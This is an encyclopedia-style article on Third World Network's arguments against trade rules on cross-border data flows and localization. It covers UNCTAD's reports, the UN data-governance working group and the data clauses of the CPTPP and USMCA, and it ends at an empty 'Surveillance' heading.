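# Third World Network on cross-border data flows, data localization and data sovereignty

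## Third World Network and the trade rules on data

Third World Network (TWN) is a non-profit research and advocacy organization headquartered in Penang, Malaysia. It works on development and on relations between rich and poor countries. Since at least 2017, its staff and writers have opposed trade rules that would limit how governments may regulate digital data leaving their territory.

Trade rules on data deal with cross-border data flows and data localization. A cross-border data flow is the movement of digital data from one country to another for storage or processing. Card payments to foreign shops and the tracking of shipping containers both depend on it. Data localization is a legal requirement to store or process certain data inside the country. Many trade negotiators regard localization as a barrier to commerce, while TWN's writers tend to regard it as part of a government's policy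 space, the freedom it keeps under its treaties to choose and change its economic policies.

Third World Network (TWN) was founded in November 1984, at the end of an international conference in Penang called "The Third World: Development or Crisis?", to strengthen cooperation among civil society groups in the South. The Consumers' Association of Penang organized the conference, and over a hundred people from 21 countries attended. TWN is legally a Malaysian company limited by guarantee, without shareholders. It reports having 47 staff, some of them part-time, and offices in Kuala Lumpur, Geneva, Delhi and Beijing. It works on trade agreements, climate change, biodiversity and access to medicines, among other issues. The Geneva staff follow the World Trade Organization (WTO) and UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, and TWN has observer or similar status at both. TWN also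 cooperates with the Malaysian government on economic and foreign affairs but is not part of it.

### Staff, reporters and guest authors

TWN states its own position most plainly in its staff's presentations. Sanya Reid Smith, listed as TWN's legal advisor and senior researcher in Digital Watch's *Could WTO e-commerce proposals help development?* (2017), moderated a session on the proposals at the WTO's Public Forum in September 2017. In slides from April 2018, *Some Implications of Some Proposed Ecommerce Rules*, Reid Smith (2018) linked the proposed rules on data flows and local servers to three areas of government work: privacy, tax records and financial regulation. She also listed sixteen ministries and authorities that the e-commerce proposals as a whole would affect, including the one responsible for car safety. She named these areas without arguing the case for each.

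Most of what TWN publishes on the subject comes from SUNS, the South-North Development Monitor, a Geneva trade news bulletin that appears most working days. The masthead of SUNS (2026) lists TWN as publisher, Chee Yoke Ling as chief editor and Kanaga Raja as editor. TWN reposts many of the articles in its own information service. Chakravarthi Raghavan, an Indian journalist who died in 2021, ran the bulletin from 1984 to 2005. Rubens Ricupero, who arrived in Geneva in 1987 as Brazil's ambassador to the WTO's predecessor and later headed UNCTAD, wrote one of the tributes in The India Forum's *Chakravarthi Raghavan* (2021). He recalled that at least fifteen groups were negotiating at once, more than most delegations from poorer countries could attend, and that these delegations learned what they had missed from Raghavan's daily accounts.

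The publishers of SUNS advertise the bulletin as covering negotiations "from the Southern perspective", and its reporters often rely on unnamed sources. In June 2026, D. Ravi Kanth reported in *WTO* (Kanth, 2026) that trade envoys who asked not to be quoted had accused the WTO's Director-General of breaching the organization's founding treaty by taking on duties under a new e-commerce agreement. He gave much of the remaining space to Jane Kelsey, a New Zealand law professor, but also printed the WTO's reply that nothing in its founding agreement prevents the Director-General from accepting such a role. The article does not state TWN's own position, although Kanth's choice of sources leaves little doubt about his sympathies.

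Sometimes it is unclear whose views an article presents. Raghavan (2019), in *Development and E-com free flow of data rules are incompatible*, set out the "key messages" of a panel held during UNCTAD's eCommerce Week. Reid Smith shared the panel with India's ambassador to the WTO, a South African diplomat and two researchers from other institutions. Richard Hill, a consultant and former official of the International Telecommunication Union, moderated, spoke, presided over the group that organized the event, and then supplied inputs for the article. The article does not attribute any of the messages to a named speaker. It is safest to credit Raghavan, who signed the article, with comparing data to oil and questioning why anyone should agree to its free flow.

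TWN's magazine, *Third World Resurgence*, gives outside authors more room. Its issue on e-commerce at the WTO is dated August/September 2017 but covers the ministerial conference held in Buenos Aires that December. In the *Editor's Note*, the editors themselves warn that the proposed rules go beyond what most people understand by electronic transactions and into "new areas of deregulation". Seven articles on e-commerce follow the conference reports. Raghavan wrote one, and the other six are by five people with posts elsewhere: Biswajit Dhar and Abhijit Das at Indian academic institutions, Parminder Jeet Singh of the Indian group IT for Change, Deborah James of a Washington research center, and Hill.

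The magazine articles all oppose the WTO proposals, but for different reasons. James calls data "the new oil". A few pages later, Hill, in *E-commerce discussions at the WTO*, considers the same comparison but rejects it, because personal data belongs to a person's private life and human rights law protects it. Dhar, in *E-commerce in the WTO*, hardly discusses data; he worries about the loss of tariffs and the shortage of broadband and secure servers in poor countries. The articles are good evidence of what TWN's editors thought worth printing, but it would be a mistake to read every argument in them as TWN policy, and a worse one to combine the arguments as if one person had made them.

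### Four things that go by similar names

Hill quotes the program of a 2017 workshop in Geneva whose organizers defined localization broadly, to include processing or storing data domestically, routing it through the region, and requiring government approval before a transfer. These measures have different effects. Marilia Maciel of the organization Diplo divides them more carefully in *Data and Digital Trade Law* (2026), a report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank based in Canada. She separates rules about where data must be from rules about when it may leave.

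The mildest localization rule is a local-copy requirement. A company must keep one copy of certain records in the country but may send other copies anywhere. Governments often apply this rule to tax and accounting records so that inspectors and courts can access them.

A local-only requirement goes much further. The company must store and process the data inside the country and may not send it out, except perhaps with case-by-case permission. Governments tend to reserve this requirement for data they consider highly sensitive, such as health or biometric records.

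A condition on transfer lets a company choose where to store data, as long as it meets the condition before sending data abroad. For instance, it may have to bind the recipient to privacy terms in a contract, or a public authority may have to find that the destination country's law protects privacy adequately. If the condition isn't met, the data must stay in the country, so a strict enough condition works like a local-only rule. The European Union's data protection law contains no localization requirement, yet Maciel reports that its conditions led many global technology firms to build data centers inside the Union. Ireland, which has low corporate taxes, was a popular location.

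Data sovereignty is the claim by a state or community that it should decide how others may use the data its people produce, and who benefits. Maciel finds the term ambiguous because governments invoke it for information security, privacy, the economic rights of communities and national development, and a measure that serves one of these aims may do nothing for another.

A ride-hailing company illustrates the differences. In *A positive agenda for discussing the digital economy at the WTO*, Singh argues that Uber sells "digital intelligence", the usable knowledge it obtains by processing data about drivers, passengers and the city. He says drivers and passengers cannot easily do without this intelligence. He rejects both Uber's claim to be a technology service and regulators' view of it as a taxi service, and asks on what basis such a company claims exclusive ownership of the data. Suppose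 a firm headquartered abroad records the start and end points, time, price and driver of every trip in a capital city.

Under a local-copy requirement, the firm rents a server in the capital and stores a duplicate of its data there. The original still goes to head office, where engineers use it to set prices and match drivers with riders. The city's transport department cannot open the duplicate because it has no password, and it has no right to ask for one unless another law obliges the firm to hand over records. A server on national soil makes such a law easier to enforce, so Reid Smith's concern about tax records is valid here, but the right to see the records has to come from the other law. That right can exist without local storage. Maciel gives the example of the United States' CLOUD Act, under which authorities can demand data from a firm wherever the firm keeps it.

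Storing the data locally does not make the firm's income easier for the country to reach. The firm pays rent and electricity for the server, but its commission on each fare goes where it went before. A local-only requirement would bring more of the computing work into the country, but the firm could do that work in a data center it rents, with its own software, and still own the results. Maciel argues more generally that the large shares of income in digital markets go to whoever controls the platform, the algorithms and the intellectual property, and that this depends only weakly on where the servers are. Data centers also employ relatively few highly skilled people. She allows for some gains in construction, energy supply and local firms' access to computing, but thinks they depend on accompanying industrial and competition policy.

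A condition on transfer would better protect passengers when their records go abroad, but it would bring the city no income. If the city wants trip records to plan bus routes, wants a local competitor to have them, or wants a share of the proceeds, it is claiming data sovereignty. To enforce that claim, the city or the state would need a data-sharing law, a tax or a competition ruling. Local storage might help with any of these, but it cannot replace them.

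### What the treaty clauses do

Trade agreements restrict these measures through two clauses. A free-flow clause requires governments to let businesses transfer data across borders as part of their business. An anti-localization clause bars governments from making businesses use or place computing facilities in the country as a condition of operating there. Both clauses normally have exceptions, and their effect depends a good deal on how those exceptions are worded.

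The free-flow and anti-localization clauses often appear together but restrict different measures. The ride-hailing firm could object to a local-copy rule under the anti-localization clause, because the rule makes it use a server in the country, but not under the free-flow clause, because the rule lets data leave. It could object to a condition on transfer only under the free-flow clause, and to a local-only requirement under both. Neither clause, in its basic form, covers a duty to give trip records to a regulator or a tax on the firm's commission, the measures most likely to bring the city income or access to the data. An opponent of the clauses therefore has to show that control over the data's location is worth keeping for what it makes possible later.

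Of the 477 agreements in TAPED, a database of digital trade provisions at the University of Lucerne, 74 (about 16 percent) had provisions on cross-border data flows in September 2025 and 44 (about 9 percent) had rules on data localization, according to figures that Maciel cites. These counts may well include non-binding provisions. Maciel traces non-binding language on data flows to a 2000 agreement between Jordan and the United States, and the first binding clause to a 2014 agreement between Mexico and Panama. Most trade agreements still lack such clauses, though she counts data transfer obligations among the most important elements of modern digital trade agreements. Until recently, few of these clauses bound the poorest countries. That began to change in February 2024, when African governments adopted a digital trade protocol with provisions on both data flows and localization, which over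 30 least developed countries may eventually ratify. No rich country is a party to the protocol, which is some evidence against the idea that only rich countries want such rules.

### From Buenos Aires to Yaoundé

TWN's attention to the subject grew as the 2017 conference approached. In August, Third World Economics' *CSOs seek change of course in lead-up to WTO meet* (2017) carried a report by Kanaga Raja on civil society groups that wanted governments to drop plans to widen the WTO's remit, and one by Kanth on the African Group's refusal to negotiate e-commerce rules. Members failed to agree on a declaration at the December conference. Some 70 of them announced that they would explore e-commerce negotiations among themselves, which became the Joint Statement Initiative (JSI). In Third World Resurgence, Das had listed free flow of data and a ban on localization among the JSI's likely rules.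 The magazine returned to digital questions in 2024 with an issue on artificial intelligence.

Malaysia, where Third World Network is based, had signed the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement that contains a free-flow clause. In October 2025, Kanth (2025) reported in *Trade* on a new agreement between Malaysia and the United States. It committed Malaysia to ensuring the transfer of data "across trusted borders", according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The commitment never took effect. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* reports that Malaysia did not ratify the agreement and that in February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariff powers on which it rested.

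In March 2026, 66 WTO members decided in Yaoundé, Cameroon, to apply the JSI's E-Commerce Agreement through interim arrangements. By then, the text no longer had the provisions that Das had warned about. Kanth (2026), in *MC14*, reported that the Biden administration had taken out those on cross-border data flows. The United States under President Trump then stayed out of the arrangements. TWN's 2026 coverage therefore focuses on procedure. Mohamadieh (2026), in *The unravelling of the WTO's institutional sanctity?*, a signed legal analysis in TWN's information service, argues that the Director-General has no mandate to serve an agreement that the full WTO membership has not accepted. The agreement needs 45 ratifications to enter into force, and its coordinators hope to have them by mid-2027. Kanth adds that the United States is pursuing its own e-commerce initiative with more than 20 WTO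 members.

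## The argument that data is a development resource

TWN's writers object to free-flow clauses partly for an economic reason. Developing countries, they argue, produce a valuable resource in the form of data, and foreign companies earn most of the money from it. Raghavan's comment of April 2019 contains much of this argument. UNCTAD documents that SUNS covered the same month explain more clearly why processing matters. Combined, they give five steps:

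1. Data is a valuable raw material.
2. Its value appears when someone pools and processes it.
3. Few firms can do this on a large scale, and most of them are in the United States or China.
4. A country that gives its data away and buys back the results loses income and the chance to learn how to do the processing.
5. Only a government that controls the terms of access to data can change this.

According to Raghavan, the panel he was reporting on said the proposed rules would guarantee a few technology giants free access to "the raw material of data owned by individuals, communities and countries". Later in the article, he calls data "in some ways akin to oil" and adds that WTO rules do not require a free flow of natural resources.

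### The comparison with oil

The comparison with oil is only partly right about the law, because trade rules restrict oil more than Raghavan suggests. Governments may leave oil in the ground and may generally tax exports. But Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's basic treaty on goods, forbids most export bans and quotas, with exceptions for purposes such as conserving exhaustible resources.

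The economic half has a bigger problem, because many people can use the same data at once without depleting it, whereas a barrel of oil that leaves the country is gone. UNCTAD's *Digital Economy Report 2021* (2021) makes this point and suggests thinking of data as something people share rather than trade. When the ride-hailing firm described earlier copies its trip records to head office, the city loses nothing. The city can't use the records because the firm won't let it see them. Holders of data can shut others out by technical or legal means, and UNCTAD argues that this gives the owners of large platforms a monopolistic position.

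The argument therefore does not depend on the comparison with oil, but without it the argument becomes a complaint about access, which local storage alone does not provide. At most, the city might bargain with the firm by threatening to ban it from sending copies abroad, if the firm needed the data enough to pay for it.

### What one country's data is worth

It is doubtful how much a firm would pay for a small country's data. UNCTAD holds that individual data have no value until someone aggregates and processes them, and that combined data are often worth more than the sum of their parts. This supports the claim that value comes from pooling data, but it weakens the position of anyone who contributes little to the pool.

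If the ride-hailing firm works in forty cities of similar size and one withholds its records, the firm loses a fortieth of its data. It probably loses less than a fortieth of what it knows about setting prices, because the other cities' records contain much of the same information. But the firm cannot use other cities' records to predict traffic in that city. The city therefore has the most bargaining power over services sold there. UNCTAD's *Digital Economy Report 2019* (2019) acknowledges that knowledge of local traffic or search habits may give local platforms an advantage, but says they are likely to struggle when they try to grow.

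Some data has few substitutes. *Data Governance for Development* (2026), a submission by the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), describes a South African speech recognition dataset that African researchers can use for free. Other users pay a fee, which funds the collection of more local data. ODET does not report how much the fee brings in, but the arrangement shows that the holder of an unusual dataset can set different terms for different users. Data also differs from oil in that someone may have to pay to create it. In Malawi, a project had to collect thousands of voice recordings before it could build an emergency reporting service for people with basic phones.

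Small countries could also pool their data or their bargaining power. In *Big Tech's control of consumer data raises concerns*, Raja reports UNCTAD's suggestion that developing countries adopt regional e-commerce and competition rules, which could give local companies larger markets and deal better with abuses by global platforms. Pooling the data itself takes a lot of work. ODET cites an index of the Amazon rainforest whose makers have spent two decades combining environmental data, and much of that work has gone into reconciling formats. Regional pools also need data to cross borders, so a country that strictly requires data to stay local would find it hard to join one.

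### Who earns the money

UNCTAD's figures support the claim that a few firms dominate. Its 2019 report found that the United States and China accounted for 90 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms, Europe for 4 percent, and Africa and Latin America together for 1 percent. These figures measure what investors think the companies are worth, not how much data they hold. UNCTAD connects the two by arguing that a platform with more users gathers more data, which helps it improve its service and attract still more users, while existing users find it hard to leave.

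UNCTAD also points out that this is not the usual divide between North and South, since China is a developing country. Foreign companies also sometimes buy locally founded ones. Raja (2019), in *Digital platforms generate opportunities and challenges*, cites three examples from UNCTAD: Walmart bought India's Flipkart, Alibaba bought Lazada in Southeast Asia, and Amazon bought Souq in the Middle East. UNCTAD adds in its 2021 report that successful regional platforms such as Mercado Libre and Jumia usually treat data much as the global companies do, on a smaller scale. A local owner may keep more of the profit in the region, but passengers and sellers don't necessarily receive any of it.

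The claim that countries lose income is harder to prove. UNCTAD warned in 2019 that countries at all levels of development risk becoming "mere providers of raw data" who must pay for digital intelligence made from it. Platforms sell targeted advertising, charge sellers fees and rent out computing services, according to *Capacity-building needed to reduce digital, data divides* (Raja 2019), an article about an UNCTAD secretariat note. A shop that buys advertisements aimed at its neighbors may be paying a foreign company for knowledge about them. But the same note lists gains, such as small firms renting data analysis instead of buying equipment and hiring analysts. No official statistics on cross-border data flows exist, and UNCTAD offers no balance of gains and losses for any country. The evidence therefore supports describing the loss only as a risk, as UNCTAD does.

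The argument's last step, that only a government that controls access to data can change things, is too strong. Governments can tax platforms or regulate their conduct without controlling any data. In February 2019, for example, Indian rules took effect that stopped e-commerce platforms from selling the products of companies in which they held a stake. But UNCTAD thinks that probably no country, particularly a developing one, can restrain the largest companies alone.

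State control doesn't guarantee that local people can use the data either. At a consultation in Pretoria, participants told ODET that data scientists could not get basic public datasets such as urban plans, and that officials routinely refused to supply documents in machine-readable formats. Raghavan seems aware of this difficulty, as he writes that developing countries need infrastructure, affordable internet access, digital literacy and national policies on sharing the revenue from data before they negotiate any new rules. The argument would be more defensible if it said that governments need these things as well as some power over access.

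### Individuals, communities and countries

The phrase Raghavan takes from the panel lists three owners of data without ranking them, and their interests can conflict. A passenger may want the ride-hailing firm to delete the records of her trips, the drivers may want to see how it sets fares, and the transport ministry may want to keep all the records. If the state owns the records, it could sell them even if the passenger and the drivers object. Hill objects to comparing data to oil because personal data belongs to private life, and that objection applies to a ministry as much as to a company.

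UNCTAD argues in its 2021 report that what matters is who has the right to access, control and use data, rather than who owns it. This is more practical, because several parties can hold different rights to the same records, but someone still has to decide who gets which right. Individual consent does not always settle this. Participants in Pretoria told ODET that many African communities hold knowledge in common, so one member's consent may give away knowledge that belongs to the whole community.

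ODET reports that once a company has combined many datasets, it is difficult to work out how much each contributed. This makes a royalty on later profits hard to calculate, which is a practical reason to charge for access instead, as the South African speech project does. Complaints about unpaid use can also arise within a country. Participants in ODET's consultations said that AI4Bharat, an Indian language project, had benefited greatly from public language data without giving anything comparable in return.

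### UNCTAD in 2019

TWN's information service often cites UNCTAD in support of the resource argument, and its reading of UNCTAD in 2019 is mostly fair. Raja reported the secretariat note at length and in its own terms. In the note, UNCTAD warned that many economies could end up in the low-value part of a global data chain, and that owning vast amounts of data helps only those who can analyze it. The main conclusion, which Raja put in his headline, was that countries need help to build capacity. UNCTAD said only that it was still under debate whether trade agreements should regulate data flows.

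The Digital Economy Report, published in September 2019, went a little further. In it, UNCTAD urged countries to improve their ability to "refine" data at home and said governments need policy space to regulate the digital economy. It also mentioned payments to individuals and collective ownership of data as ideas to try, but it did not recommend localization.

The agreement between UNCTAD and TWN's authors is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. In the acknowledgements of its 2019 report, UNCTAD credits Parminder Jeet Singh, who had written about Uber and digital intelligence in TWN's magazine, with major substantive inputs. His involvement likely helps explain why the report uses similar language.

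### Kanth on the 2021 report

Two years later, the coverage departed further from what UNCTAD had said. Kanth (2021), in *UNCTAD calls for taking "data flows" out of trade negotiations*, wrote that the new report highlighted the need to remove data flows from the JSI and from agreements such as the CPTPP. There is some support for this in the report. UNCTAD states that cross-border data flows are neither e-commerce nor trade, criticizes trade negotiations as closed, and would prefer to hold the global debate at the United Nations.

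But UNCTAD's position is narrower than the headline. It says that governments should not regulate data flows "purely" as trade, and that new regulations should take trade into account along with other subjects. In the overview, UNCTAD does not ask governments to take data flows out of trade negotiations. Attentive readers could have noticed the difference in Kanth's own article, which quotes UNCTAD objecting to treating the issues "just" through a trade lens.

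Kanth also omits the parts of UNCTAD's position that his opponents would welcome. UNCTAD wants data to flow across borders "as freely as necessary and possible", provided that countries share the benefits fairly and address risks to human rights and security. It expects neither strict localization nor fully free flows to meet countries' needs. It wants global rules partly because a patchwork of national ones raises costs, especially for small firms in developing countries. Supporters of digital trade rules make a similar argument. *Clash of narratives on data flows between UNCTAD, US & WTO* (Kanth, 2022) reports the WTO Director-General's argument that common rules, along with action on the digital divide, would make it easier for businesses of all sizes to trade online. She and UNCTAD largely agree on this point, although Kanth presents them as clashing.

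The October article also has a sourcing problem. Several statements that Kanth credits to unnamed trade officials match UNCTAD's overview almost word for word. One official supposedly said that existing international frameworks "(like the WTO)" are not fit for purpose. The sentence is UNCTAD's, except for the words in parentheses. Perhaps the officials were reading from the report, or Kanth mixed up his notes. Either way, readers would take these statements as outside support for UNCTAD, when they mostly repeat what UNCTAD wrote and are more critical of the WTO.

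In the 2022 article, an unnamed negotiator tells Kanth that UNCTAD had "significantly shifted its earlier stand on the free flow of data". Judging by its publications, the change was smaller. UNCTAD had not defended free flow in the 2019 note or report, and it moved from leaving the choice of forum open to preferring the UN. The negotiator may have been thinking of UNCTAD's leadership. Raghavan cites a SUNS headline from April 2019 in which UNCTAD's Secretary-General tells countries that the e-commerce talks are a reality and that they had better join.

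### Two complaints about UNCTAD

The October article also contains two objections to the report, alongside the praise. An unnamed official welcomed the proposal for a UN role but told Kanth that calling data a "global public good" may backfire, because countries "may lose the right to own and control their data".

Economists call something a public good when one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others and it is hard to exclude anyone. UNCTAD listed "dealing with data as a (global) public good" among the priorities for global governance but did not define the phrase in its overview. If the phrase meant that anyone may use any country's data, the companies best equipped to process data would gain the most, and the official would be right to worry. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network that promotes the use of data for development, raises a similar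 concern about AI developers' growing use of open government data.

The principle could also give countries access to records they cannot see now, if it were applied to the data that platforms keep to themselves, a possibility the official did not mention. UNCTAD put "establishing terms of access to data" on the same list, which suggests that it did not mean unlimited access for all. ODET found broad support for a compromise in which some data is open by default and communities keep control of the data they hold in common. That would address much of the official's concern, but whoever draws the line between the two kinds of data would still have to decide the difficult cases.

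Kanth makes the other complaint himself. He ends by saying that UNCTAD stressed the pitfalls of localization when it should have made countries aware of the need to process their own data, since data centers are the "new factories" of the digital world. UNCTAD did warn that localization "does not automatically result in domestic data value addition". But it also said that all countries will need to spend more on their capacity to create and capture value from data, and that many will need outside help to do so. UNCTAD therefore recommended the capacity Kanth wanted, but doubted that requiring local storage would produce it. His comparison with factories doesn't resolve that doubt, which Maciel shares.

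### The United Nations as a forum

UNCTAD prefers the UN because every country has a seat there, while developing countries tend to be underrepresented in other global and regional initiatives. But UN talks can also end without agreement. In April 2019, government experts met at UNCTAD to agree on non-binding recommendations. According to Raghavan, developed countries refused to accept any reference to "data ownership", "economic value of data" or "data policies", and the group made no recommendations.

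The UN tried again after September 2024, when its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding framework for digital cooperation. In it, they asked the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, a UN body that UNCTAD serves, to set up a working group on data governance. Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance* describes a group of 27 governments and 27 members from business, civil society, academia and the technical community. It works on four subjects: principles, compatibility between data systems, sharing the benefits of data, and "safe, secure and trusted" data flows. UN members agreed to look for ways to facilitate cross-border flows as well as share their benefits, so a move to the UN may not favor restrictions.

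The old disagreements came back at the first meeting, in May 2025. The United States argued that governments should manage data nationally, in line with their sovereignty, and that the group should exchange information rather than write universal principles. Four years earlier, Kanth had reported that the United States wanted no restrictions on cross-border data flows. Powerful countries can evidently use sovereignty to oppose UN rules, just as poor countries use it to oppose trade rules. The Gambia and civil society members asked for explicit attention to unequal power. The group eventually decided to work by consensus and have the chair record any remaining disagreements.

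By late 2025, the group had produced a compilation of existing principles and summaries of written submissions. The summary on sharing benefits, based on 23 contributions, called for more research on who gains from data-driven innovation. The lack of such research also weakens the claim about lost income. Draft terms of reference from CSTD (2025) provided for five meetings and a report to the General Assembly before 10 September 2026, but the schedule slipped. UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026), an announcement for 4–5 November, still lists preparing that report as the purpose of the meetings. The group can only make recommendations, so the report would not bind any government or company.

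The compact is due for review in 2027. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, warns that a little-noticed decision about the review's scope could determine whether poorer countries have any say in shaping digital rules. Schoemaker gives this warning even though he works for the UN's own university and believes the UN is uniquely placed to build consensus.

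## The case against binding rules on data flows and data storage

Unlike the UN working group's recommendations, trade agreements bind governments, and members can enforce them by withdrawing tariff cuts from a country that breaks the rules. Raghavan wrote in 2019 that WTO negotiators were drawing on the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), the successor to NAFTA, and on the trans-Pacific agreement that the United States helped write and then abandoned, which the other eleven countries revived as the CPTPP.

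### The wording of the clauses

Article 14.11 of the CPTPP, its free-flow clause, requires each member to "allow the cross-border transfer of information by electronic means" (reproduced in the NUS Centre for International Law's *Selected provisions*, 2023). This includes personal data and applies whenever a "covered person" makes the transfer in the course of business. Covered persons are, roughly, investors and service suppliers from member countries.

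The USMCA's version forbids governments to "prohibit or restrict" such transfers. Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission fact finding investigation*, a submission to a US government inquiry, prefers this wording because it treats free movement as normal, whereas "allow" suggests that restriction is the default.

The CPTPP and the USMCA have nearly identical anti-localization clauses. Under both, a government may not require a covered person to "use or locate computing facilities" in its territory as a condition of doing business there. *Data Localization* (Medine, 2024) quotes the CPTPP clause, and *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (Rangel, Vipra and Wallach, 2026) quotes the USMCA clause. The USMCA defines a computing facility as a server or storage device for commercial use (International Trade Administration, *Digital Trade*, 2023).

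The two agreements differ more in their exceptions. A CPTPP member may depart from either clause to achieve a "legitimate public policy objective" if its measure does not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably, is not a disguised restriction on trade, and restricts no more than the objective requires. The USMCA has a similar exception for data flows but none in its anti-localization clause. A government that wants to require local storage has to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, which cover matters such as public order, health and compliance with privacy law. Even the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry blog that supports both clauses, says the USMCA leaves less room for exceptions.

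The CPTPP also recognizes that each member "may have its own regulatory requirements" on data transfers. In its *TPP ecommerce chapter analysis*, the US consumer group Public Citizen warns against reading this as an exception that overrides the main obligation.

Some agreements are much looser. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, compares several in its review of Southeast Asia, *Maximising the benefits of cross-border data flow regulation*. Under RCEP, an Asia-Pacific agreement to which Malaysia also belongs, a government may take the measures "that it considers necessary", and no member can bring a dispute over the e-commerce chapter.

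### A rule on hospital scans

Suppose a CPTPP member wants its software firms to build programs that detect tumors in medical images. It orders all hospitals to store and process their scans inside the country and bans copies from leaving. A cloud company from another member keeps the scans of several private hospitals on servers abroad. The company complains to its government, which brings a case.

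The data clauses probably do not cover public hospitals. The e-commerce chapter does not apply to information "held or processed by or on behalf of" a government, according to the copy of the original trans-Pacific text in Thư Viện Pháp Luật's *Hiệp định TPP* (2015). The agreement's rules on services might still matter, but a country whose state hospitals treat most patients could keep a large collection of scans at home without justifying it under the data clauses.

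For the private hospitals, the order breaks both clauses. It stops the cloud company from sending copies abroad in the course of business, and it requires the company to use a server in the country. The government therefore needs the exception, and in trade disputes the party that invokes an exception normally has to prove that it applies.

The government must then name its objective. The order is meant to develop a software industry, not to protect patient privacy, which would be easy to defend as legitimate. Article 14.11 does not list the objectives that count as legitimate, so a panel might or might not accept economic development.

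Whether the order passes the discrimination test depends on who may use the scans. If any company, local or foreign, may work on them inside the country, the government has a reasonable defense. If only locally owned firms may, the order looks like protection for those firms, and the defense probably fails.

The last test is whether the order restricts more than the objective requires. The complaining government would suggest that hospitals instead deposit a copy of each scan, without the patient's name, in a national archive that licenses the scans to local developers. Those developers would get the same images, and the cloud company could keep serving its customers. This alternative would make the ban on copies leaving the country hard to defend. A rule that required only a local copy would be easier to defend, although the defending government would still have to explain why the copy must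 be on a server in the country.

The government's best answer is that access is not enough, because local firms may never catch up if foreign companies with more money and computing power can train their software on the same scans. This is a serious economic argument, but a government that makes it is in effect admitting that the ban is meant to keep competitors out. The CPTPP therefore lets a government supply its own firms with data but makes it hard to deny the data to their foreign rivals. How large a loss of policy space this is depends on how much a new industry needs exclusive data, which may well differ between hospital scans and taxi trips.

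The order would be harder to defend under the USMCA. A footnote to the free-flow exception rules out measures that treat transfers differently solely because they cross a border, if this puts foreign suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. A local-copy rule would also fail if its purpose were to help software firms, because the general exceptions do not include industrial policy. But a law that required hospitals to share scans with approved developers, without restricting where the servers are located, would comply with both data clauses in both agreements.

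### The objections

In his 2019 comment, Raghavan calls the rules "highly premature" because even advanced countries barely understand the effects of digital technology. He says they would "cast in stone" the business models of a few technology giants. He also doubts that the rules would protect privacy, because they treat it only as an exception to the free flow of data. Reid Smith makes none of these objections in her 2018 slides. Her long list of consequences, from car emissions to the safety of nuclear power stations, is about a different clause, on software source code.

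Katherine Tai, the US Trade Representative under President Biden, also argued that the rules were premature. Rangel and colleagues report that she said it would be "policy suicide" to set international data rules before the United States had its own laws on privacy and security. If that was true for the country that had promoted the rules, it is at least as true for a country with no data protection law.

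Raghavan's second objection is weaker. The clauses leave governments free to tax the largest companies, break them up or make them share data. They also protect transfers by small exporters. A large company can afford a server in every country more easily than a new competitor can, so localization may strengthen the firms that Raghavan wants to restrain.

Raghavan is right that, legally, a government has to justify a privacy rule that restricts transfers. But so far, CPTPP membership has not kept countries from regulating. The OECD describes two members that regulate differently. Since June 2025, Malaysia has let companies send personal data to countries with comparable protection, and it recommends safeguards such as contracts. Vietnam has required prior approval for exports of "core" data since July 2025, under a law that defines the term broadly. Either the exceptions are wider than Raghavan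 feared or no other member has been willing to test them.

Reid Smith's point about financial regulation also has a partial answer. The USMCA's digital chapter does not cover financial firms that fall under the agreement's financial services chapter, which has its own rules on where they keep data. In a joint statement that Medine quotes, the United States and Singapore oppose localization in finance only "as long as financial regulators have access" to the data they need.

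Another objection is that later governments cannot easily undo the rules. Rangel and colleagues make it in their paper for the South Centre, an organization of developing-country governments, pointing out that the members of a trade agreement can change its rules only by consensus. A government can also withdraw, but it then gives up the whole agreement, including the tariff cuts its exporters rely on. The US stopped promoting data clauses in 2023, yet in October 2026 the *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*, kept by the trade compliance association ICPA, still described the USMCA's digital rules as "fully binding".

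### What restrictions cost

Opponents of localization can point to joint modelling that the OECD and the WTO published in 2025. According to the OECD's summary, world exports would rise by 3.6 percent and world GDP by 1.8 percent if every country let data leave under safeguards. The modelling links economic losses to stricter systems, but also to having no rules on data flows at all. One likely reason for the losses without rules is that companies hesitate to send data to a country that does not protect it.

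These figures are a good argument against every country restricting data, but they are less informative about a single developing country. The gain assumes that all countries change their rules together, and a world total does not show who receives the income. The modelling also compares kinds of regulation, not treaties, and a country could adopt the recommended safeguards without making a binding commitment to keep them. A worldwide average also cannot establish whether twenty years of protected access to scans would produce a competitive software industry.

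Other research raises a similar difficulty. The OECD cites studies that link restrictive data rules to lower productivity, but notes that the effect is more robust for limits on using data at home than for limits on sending it abroad, the only kind that free-flow clauses address. The OECD singles out one study of the treaty provisions themselves, in which Spiezia and Tscheke found an effect on trade but did not explicitly assess how it varied with the strictness of the provisions.

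Medine, writing for the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, is more concerned with the cost to poor customers. A small lender can rent cheap computing from a cloud company abroad. If the law requires local servers, the lender pays more and passes the cost on to its customers, so Medine calls localization a "tax" on the poor. He adds that payment companies find it harder to detect fraud when they cannot combine records from several countries. In the hospital example, a rural clinic that sends its scans abroad for analysis might have to pay more or do without the analysis.

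Medine uses "localization" broadly, to include conditions on transfer such as the European Union's, so his count of over 60 countries with some form of localization covers some laws that don't require a local server. The cost he describes is still plausible, and Raghavan doesn't answer it. Raghavan argues instead that small firms in developing countries need payment systems and physical delivery more than they need data rules. That may be true, but these firms can also need data rules.

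The best reply available to TWN is that these studies estimate the cost of restricting data, while a free-flow clause takes away the right to restrict it. A government can reject the clause and still let data flow freely, while keeping the option of protecting hospital scans later if a local industry begins to look realistic. Foreign companies may invest less where the rules could change, but none of the figures above measures that effect.

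Governments could also exempt developing countries from the rules on data flows and localization. Nigeria proposed this in the JSI, according to Charles Kenny's foreword to Medine's paper. Only 7 of the 89 WTO members then in the talks were African, which helps explain why such proposals had few supporters.

### Surveillance

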